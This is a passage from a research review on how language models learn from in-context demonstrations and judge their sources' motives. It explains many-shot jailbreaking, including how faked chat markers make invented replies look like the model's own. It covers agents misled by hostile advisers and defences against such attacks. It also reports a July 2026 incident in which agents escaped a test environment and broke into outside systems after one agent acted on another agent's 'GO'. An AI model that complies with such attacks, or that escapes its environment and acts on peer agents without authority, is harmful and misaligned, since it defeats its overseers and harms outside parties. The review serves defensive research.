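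The 2/3 threshold applies when the source really is hostile. If 90% of sources are helpful, a learner with t = 0.9 should still do better on average than a literal learner. Hostile sources mislead it more, but its gains from helpful sources outweigh those losses. Under the squared penalty from the robot example in the previous section, its average penalty over all sources is 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the literal learner.

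The learner should also adjust its trust in the teacher as evidence comes in. Seeing example a lowers that trust only slightly, from 90% to about 85%, because the adversary looks just like a helpful teacher of A. If the learner later checks independently and finds that b fits the rule too, trust should fall further, to 69%, because a helpful teacher of B would probably have shown b.

These numbers depend on the assumptions of a toy problem, which has two equally likely rules and a learner who knows exactly how each kind of source behaves. A less determined adversary, with α = −1, would show example a only 3/4 of the time, and the one-example threshold would drop from 2/3 to 1/2. An adversary who can lie could do better than one who can't. With more than two rules, an adversary could also pick examples to suit a learner's suspicions, as Ransom and colleagues' pirates did. A real learner would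 also have to consider careless sources.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that a prompt containing many demonstrations of an assistant giving harmful answers could do this. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed completely with 5 demonstrations and worked consistently with 256. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral were also vulnerable. These models are now old, so the results are mainly useful for what they suggest about how models learn from examples.

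Anil and colleagues measured how surprising a harmful answer was to the model, as the negative logarithm of its probability. On average this followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, n:

surprise = C × n^(−s) + K

C sets the initial surprise, s sets how quickly it falls, and K is its floor. For illustration, if C = 8, s = 0.5 and K = 0, the surprise halves every time the number of demonstrations quadruples. The probability of the harmful answer is then 0.03% after one demonstration, 2% after four, 14% after 16, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256. An attack like this would look harmless in any test that stopped at five demonstrations.

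Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning, which also followed power laws on harmless tasks. Within one model family, larger models learned faster from the demonstrations, on both harmful and harmless tasks.

Safety training raised the initial surprise but did not reduce s. With the illustrative numbers, doubling C would quadruple the number of demonstrations an attack needed to reach the same probability, but the attack could still reach it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, later found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B, however, and substantially flattened it with further training.

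A suspicious learner should behave differently. In the two-rule example, a learner that takes the possibility of an adversary seriously reaches a ceiling however many examples it sees, which for the power law would mean a high floor K. But Anil and colleagues saw no levelling off on harmful requests even with very long prompts, and safety training did not noticeably raise K. On questions about malevolent personality traits, models eventually adopted the bad behaviour almost completely.

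The comparison is loose, because complying with a request isn't the same as believing a rule. A model might recognise an attack and comply anyway. The demonstrations were also fabricated, which gives a vigilant learner another reason for doubt that the toy learner lacks. But if the models were discounting examples because of who might have written them, the discount was too small to show in these curves.

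### Mixing harmless and harmful demonstrations

If every demonstration is harmful, it's hard to tell whether a model is learning to comply with anything or learning something more specific about harmful requests. Dai and Patel (2026) separated these possibilities in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*. Some of their demonstrations paired a harmless request with a helpful answer, and others paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. They measured how often models complied with 1,404 new harmful requests, testing each one twice with different demonstrations.

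They compared three hypotheses:

- **Total count.** Only the total number of compliant demonstrations matters, so a harmless one has the same effect as a harmful one.
- **Harmful count.** Only the harmful demonstrations matter. The model already answers harmless requests, so seeing more of them adds nothing.
- **Joint count.** Both kinds matter, but not equally. Harmless demonstrations might increase harmful compliance (*amplification*) or reduce it (*dilution*).

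To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel kept the number of demonstrations fixed and varied the share that were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B generally complied more as the share rose. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied at any share, but the share still made a statistically detectable difference with 32 or more demonstrations. These results rule out the total-count hypothesis for all four models.

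To choose between the other two hypotheses, they fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, added varying numbers of harmless ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(harmful demonstrations + 1) + β₂ log(harmless demonstrations + 1)

If β₂ is zero, harmless demonstrations have no effect. A positive β₂ means amplification and a negative one means dilution. The last column of the table uses natural logarithms to convert each coefficient into the predicted effect of adding 31 harmless demonstrations to a prompt that had none.

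| Model | β₂ | Effect of 31 harmless demonstrations on the odds of complying |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.20 | multiplied by 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.18 | multiplied by 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.01 (not significant) | multiplied by 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.03 | multiplied by 1.12 |

The dilution in Gemma and Llama is large enough to matter. The harmless demonstrations didn't cause it by pushing the harmful ones further from the final request, because Dai and Patel put the harmless ones first. The amplification in GPT-OSS-20B is statistically significant but tiny. Dai and Patel suggest that the model's safety training may not have included mixtures like these, but this is a guess.

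They could also see how the effect changed during training, because OLMo's developers released intermediate versions. After *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, β₂ was +0.09, so harmless demonstrations made OLMo more willing to comply with harmful requests. The next stage was a form of *preference training*, which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable. After this stage, β₂ was −0.01 and no longer significant, and it hardly changed in the final stage, reinforcement learning.

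Preference training therefore seems to have separated general helpfulness from willingness to help with harm. This change differs in kind from the one Anil and colleagues found, because it altered what the harmless examples counted as evidence for. But the result comes from one model and one sequence of training. The preference data might have mattered more than the method, and Dai and Patel leave open whether anything similar happened inside the model.

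### Do these patterns need a teacher?

Suppose a model is trying to work out whether it is reading about a careful assistant that rarely answers harmful requests or one that answers everything. A compliant answer to a harmful request is evidence for the second. The evidence from a harmless request depends on how that request got into the prompt.

Under weak sampling, somebody picked the requests without regard to the assistant. Either assistant would have answered the harmless requests, so they are not evidence for one over the other. This is the harmful-count hypothesis, and it matches the final version of OLMo. Under strong sampling, the demonstrations are drawn at random from the requests that the assistant answered. Nearly all the requests answered by a careful assistant would be harmless, so each harmless demonstration is evidence for the careful assistant, which produces dilution. A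 model that simply continued the pattern "the assistant complies" would show amplification, as OLMo did after supervised fine-tuning.

A pedagogic learner should also show dilution, and more of it than a learner who assumes strong sampling. A teacher trying to convey "answer everything" would have little reason to show a harmless request, because the careful assistant would answer it too. But the observed effect is far weaker than even strong sampling predicts. If harmless and harmful requests were equally common, a single harmless demonstration should roughly halve the odds of "answers everything". Gemma needed about 31 to halve its odds of complying, so there is no extra dilution for pedagogic reasoning to explain.

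Dai and Patel suggest that harmless demonstrations reinforce a "helpful and harmless" persona in Gemma and Llama. This is much like inferring which assistant one is reading about, which doesn't require reasoning about a teacher. Bigelow and colleagues' formula for belief in a persona also has no term for a teacher. Persona inference fits the dilution well, but Dai and Patel didn't measure the persona separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

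Copying alone is a weaker explanation of why models comply. Dai and Patel also ran a version in which every demonstrated answer began with "Answer:". Llama used this opening in 87% of its refusals, so it could copy the demonstrations' format while rejecting their content. With a different fixed phrase, Gemma used it in 52% of the answers where it complied but in only 0.1% of its refusals. Whatever makes a model copy the format is therefore not enough to make it comply. But Anil and colleagues showed that simplified versions of induction heads, the components that copy what followed an earlier match, can produce power laws, so the shape of the many-shot curve is not evidence that models have beliefs about personas or teachers.

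The decisive experiment proposed earlier, which changes only the account of who chose the examples, would also work with these mixed demonstrations. Experimenters could tell the model in the prompt that the developer picked them as examples of good behaviour, or that a stranger who wanted it to misbehave wrote them. A model that assumes a helpful teacher by default should respond to the harmful demonstrations about as strongly when given no explanation as when told that the developer chose them, and much less strongly when told about the stranger. Neither Anil and colleagues nor Dai and Patel tried this. The closest they came was a warning about jailbreaks, which cut the success of one attack on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%, but a warning can work as an instruction to refuse without changing what the model infers about the examples' purpose.

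## Can a model judge why it is being shown something?

The trust calculation in the previous section started from t, the learner's confidence that its source is helpful. In practice, a learner has to estimate t from clues, such as who the source is and what they stand to gain. Sperber, Clément and colleagues proposed in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for this, because anyone who relies on what others say risks accepting errors and lies.

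### A speaker with mixed motives

The standard model of teaching assumes a helpful teacher, and models of deception usually assume an opponent. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, model speakers in between, who care partly about the listener and partly about themselves. Such a speaker values each action a that the listener might take as follows:

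R_joint(a) = λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)

R_L(a) is what the listener gains from the action and R_S(a) is what the speaker gains. The weight λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The speaker chooses what to say, u, by predicting how a trusting listener would react:

P_speaker(u | R_S, R_L, λ) ∝ exp[ β × sum over actions of R_joint(a) × π(a | u) ]

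Here π(a | u) is the probability that a trusting listener takes action a after hearing u, and β sets how reliably the speaker picks the most rewarding thing to say. A vigilant listener works backwards from the advice:

P_listener(R_L | u) ∝ P_speaker(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

The listener sums over its uncertainty about the speaker's motives. A pedagogic learner reasons in much the same way, except that it assumes it already knows the teacher's goal.

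Suppose one of two credit cards is right for the listener, with equal odds, and a friend recommends the first. The right card is worth 1 to the listener. If the friend earns a bonus for the recommended card, that is worth 1 to the friend. A trusting listener would simply take the recommended card. With β = 4, the vigilant listener's belief that the friend has recommended the right card is:

| Friend's benevolence (λ) | No bonus | Bonus for the recommended card |
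|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 92% |
| 1 | 98% | 98% |

The bonus matters most for friends of low or middling benevolence. At λ = 0.5, a friend with a bonus would recommend the first card half the time even if it were the wrong one, so the recommendation is weak evidence. A purely selfish friend's advice is worthless with or without a bonus. In simulations by Oktar and colleagues, listeners likewise ignored speakers they believed to be entirely self-interested.

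A λ of 0 describes a salesperson better than it describes an enemy. An enemy gains when the listener loses, which requires a negative link between the speaker's and listener's rewards. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) extends the model to include such links and tests it on people.

In its first experiment, 626 American adults rated a recommended credit card, house or medicine. Each person judged 16 combinations of adviser and incentive. For the card, the advisers ranged from a stranger to a romantic partner and the bonuses from nothing to $1,000. The model's average predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.94 or higher in all three scenarios. But a simple rule, benevolence minus incentive, explained individual ratings just as well as the model did. Each accounted for about 32% of the variation.

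A second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished between the two explanations by linking the adviser's reward to the listener's. In the credit card scenario, for example, the two split the bonus. A vigilant listener should then find a large bonus reassuring, and people did. The model's correlations were 0.96 in each scenario, while the rule of thumb's were negative. People might still have been switching between two rules of thumb, but they would have needed to know when to switch.

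### Language models as listeners

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested language models in three experiments. The first adapts a game from Watson and Morgan's *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate the difference between the number of blue circles and the number of yellow ones. The second player's pictures are harder but have the same answers. After guessing, the second player sees either a number the first player offers as advice or, by spying, the first player's own answer. The second player may then revise the guess.

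Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, shifted their answers less towards advice than towards answers obtained by spying. They also shifted their answers more when the players shared a reward than when the players competed.

This comes close to the decisive experiment proposed earlier, because the models responded to how the information reached them. However, the first player could advise a number other than its own answer, so the numbers may have differed between the two conditions. A single number also isn't an example of a rule, so the result doesn't show that a model would generalise differently when someone chose the examples deliberately.

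Asking the models to reason step by step made them rely more on the other player's number. In three of four cases they moved over 60% of the way to it, whereas people moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied answers.

For the second experiment, Wu and colleagues gave models the scenarios with 16 combinations of adviser and incentive. They compared each model's ratings with people's, and with the predictions of the vigilance model when it used that language model's own ratings of trust and incentives:

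| Language model | Correlation with people | Correlation with the vigilance model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| o1 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

The last three are reasoning models, and Wu and colleagues conclude that such models are less vigilant. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the vigilance model was 0.79 when it received the advice itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it. However, the experiment limited reasoning models to 750 tokens (word fragments) of output, which may have cut their reasoning short, and ran them only 10 times per condition, compared with 40 for most other models. They were also early reasoning models, so the gap may not exist in current ones.

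Two things make the high scores at the top of the table less impressive. Each model rated all 16 combinations in one conversation, which made the changes in adviser and incentive easy to notice. The rule of thumb also does about as well as the full vigilance model when the adviser's reward is unrelated to the listener's. So a language model that had learned "trust friends, distrust commissions" could score highly without considering what the adviser would have said in other circumstances. Scenarios in which the adviser and listener share rewards would be a better test.

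### Paid endorsements

The third experiment used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the quality of the product, how good the deal was for the channel, and how much the channel cared about its viewers. The correlations with the vigilance model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19.

Wu and colleagues then added a sentence asking the models to consider the channel's motives, intentions and incentives. This raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, eight of them by a statistically significant amount, but the highest correlation was only 0.31. Correlations were also generally higher for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest, which fits the suggestion that other details distract the models.

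It is hard to say how serious this failure is. Every speaker in these videos was paid, so their incentives may have differed too little to produce a high correlation, even for a careful reader. A real product's quality also depends on details that the vigilance model leaves out. Wu and colleagues compared the language models only with the vigilance model here, and people might not have scored much higher.

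*Beyond Skepticism*, by Chen and colleagues, essentially repeats these three experiments as translation lessons, even adding noise to the inputs in the first. It reports better results from prompts that describe teaching motives, including a correlation of 0.958 with human judgements, but it adds little independent evidence.

### Agents with a hostile adviser

Newer models can also be too trusting when they have a task to complete. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 problems of three kinds. The models had to find a safe download among real websites that included malware, pick the best of four online listings when one was a scam, or identify which of four code changes fixed a security flaw.

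Another model, GPT-5, acted as an adviser. It knew the right answer, and the experimenters told it either to help or to mislead the agent. The agents knew only that the suggestions came from an external adviser. On average, they succeeded about 71% of the time without advice, 91% with a helpful adviser and 31% with a hostile one. Models that did better alone were not reliably better at resisting hostile advice.

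The agents could often tell good advice from bad. When asked to rate advised actions from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal), they gave hostile suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents trusted the adviser naively, and speculate that this may come from training models to satisfy users. A simpler possibility is that the models don't evaluate advice unless something prompts them to, just as GPT-4o didn't apply its knowledge of numbers unprompted in the number game.

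Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a warning in the prompt that the advice could be helpful or manipulative. The other, a "vigilance harness", splits the decision into three separate queries:

1. One query reads the advice and extracts the action it recommends.
2. Another rates that action as v, from −1 to 1, without seeing the adviser's arguments.
3. A third chooses an action without seeing the advice or the rating.

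The harness then updates its trust in the adviser, also called λ:

P(helpful | v) = (1 + v)λ ÷ [ (1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ) ]

new λ = λ + ½ × |v| × [ P(helpful | v) − λ ]

If the adviser and the agent favour different actions, the harness follows the adviser only when the new λ exceeds τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone. If λ starts at 0.5 and τ is 0.7, advice with a perfect rating raises λ only to 0.75, and any rating below about 0.89 leaves it below τ. For a single decision, the harness therefore ignores nearly all advice that the agent disagrees with.

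The average success rates reflect this:

| Protection | Hostile adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

An agent with the harness performs almost the same as one with no adviser. By these averages, the harness works best only when between about 61% and 68% of advisers are helpful. Above that range, trusting everyone works best, and below it, ignoring everyone does. These thresholds weight all failures equally, but downloading a virus is much worse than missing a bargain, so accounting for severity would favour more caution.

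The harness also doesn't account for why the adviser made a suggestion. An honest adviser who makes a mistake loses as much trust as a liar does, and a liar gains trust when the advice looks good.

### Stating the intent before answering

Several defences against jailbreaks have a model work out what a request is really for before answering it. The simplest do this with a prompt. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) instead trained models to do it, using a method called INTENT-FT.

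Yeo and colleagues started their training data with 100 disguised harmful requests, each paired with the plain request behind it. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote an explanation of each hidden intent, followed by a safe answer. Yeo and colleagues then added five harmless requests for every harmful one (ten for GPT-4.1-mini), also with statements of intent, so that the model would learn to state the intent of every request, not just suspicious ones. After training, a marker at the end of each request makes the model begin its response by stating the intent.

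They tested the method with 100 harmful requests. The table shows how often two strong attacks succeeded. PAIR uses an attacking model to rewrite a request over several rounds, and the "adaptive attack" searches for wording that gets past the model's refusals.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Prompted to analyse intent | INTENT-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive | 90% | 17% | 7% |
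| Qwen-2.5-7B | PAIR | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Adaptive | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Adaptive | 63% | 48% | 0% |

Training worked better than prompting in every row. Ordinary safety training hardly reduced PAIR's success, but its data contained no disguised requests, so that comparison does not isolate the value of stating the intent. Training a model on the same disguised requests and safe answers, without the statements of intent, would show how much the statements add. Yeo and colleagues report that statements of intent written by a trained model also help to protect a model without that training, which suggests that the statements are useful in themselves.

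Another weakness of prompting, found by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Reactivating Alignment*, is that a hostile request can override the instruction to analyse its intent, because the model reads both as part of the same text.

None of this shows whether stating the intent protects a model from adversarial demonstrations. Yeo and colleagues did not test few-shot attacks, which put harmful examples in the prompt, because these succeeded less than half the time even without a defence. The method may also be poorly suited to such attacks, because the final request in a many-shot jailbreak can be openly harmful rather than disguised. A model would need to infer why the prompt contains 200 examples of an assistant complying, but INTENT-FT trains it to infer only what the request is for.

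### Defences that do not consider intent

Other defences deal with harmful demonstrations without inferring who wrote them. Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the many-shot power law in Llama-3.1-8B by training the model further on about 4,000 examples. Some contained dozens of demonstrations of an assistant being insulting or answering harmful questions, followed by a proper response to the last message. Others were normal conversations, or number sequences that the model could continue only by learning from the examples in the prompt. The trained model resisted nearly all of the longest attacks. It could still learn a harmless task from demonstrations, and it refused fewer innocent requests than before.

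They combined this with input cleaning. Chat models use special markers to separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies. An attacker who copies these markers can make invented replies look like the model's own. Cleaning removes the markers from the user's input, so the attacker has to make up labels instead. In three of the four datasets, cleaning alone stopped the longest attacks from working.

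Cleaning changes who appears to have written the demonstrations but not their content, so this result could mean that models give more weight to behaviour they take to be their own. Pattern copying could also explain it, since demonstrations with homemade labels look less like the reply the model is about to write. Telling the model in plain words who wrote the demonstrations, while keeping the markers the same, would help separate the two explanations.

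*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeEnd, a defence that requires no training. It adds one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal after the user's final message. Across four kinds of attack and two sets of harmful requests, SafeEnd cut the attacks' average success rate from 76.7% to 2.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 1.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. It hardly changed how often the models refused innocent requests.

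The safe example worked far better at the end of the prompt than anywhere else. On one set of requests, many-shot attacks on Llama succeeded 63.5% of the time with no defence, 58% with the safe example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain the attack by treating each harmful demonstration as a small training step, which the safe example then reverses. But if the steps simply added up, their order should matter much less. The result fits better with Kossen and colleagues' finding that examples near the end of a prompt have more influence.

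It is also hard to explain as reasoning about a teacher, because a learner who suspected that an attacker had chosen the first 32 examples should discount them no matter where the safe example appeared.

These defences work better against harmful demonstrations than any method researchers have shown that relies on inferring intent. However, they depend on the model already knowing that it should refuse the request. If someone picks true but misleading examples to teach a wrong rule about tax forms or medical codes, the request gives the model no reason to refuse. The only protection then is for the model to doubt how the examples were chosen, and neither team tested for that.

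### Whose intent counts?

The vigilance model helps a listener decide whether to believe advice. A language model also has to decide whose wishes to act on, because its prompt can contain text from a developer, a user, and strangers whose web pages or emails it reads.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its public framework for how its models should behave. The framework centers on a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the framework, within boundaries that OpenAI sets. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want.

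Demonstrations are a less clear signal of intent. A user who pastes in three examples may want the model to imitate them, correct them or find what they have in common. The person who wrote the examples may also have had different goals from the person who put them in the prompt.

An agent can mean well and still lack the authority to give permission. Robinson and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's internal models got out of a test environment and broke into outside systems. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm. When another agent wrote "GO" on a shared message board, the first took this as authorisation and ran the code. Judging more accurately whether the other agent meant well would not have been enough to prevent this mistake, because that agent had no right to give permission either way.

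A model that correctly infers what examples are meant to teach shouldn't always follow them. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise customer emails, and one email contains three sample summaries that all praise the sender's product. A pedagogic learner would correctly infer that the sender chose these examples to teach it to praise the product. The model still shouldn't do so, because the user asked only for summaries. The standard model of teaching rules out this conflict by assuming that the learner should always adopt the rule the teacher means to convey.

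An experiment could test whether models make this distinction by placing the same demonstrations in the developer's instructions, the user's message, or a document the user wants summarised. A model that tracks both intent and authority should be able to describe the demonstrated rule in all three cases but apply it only in the first two. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Robinson and colleagues made this comparison.
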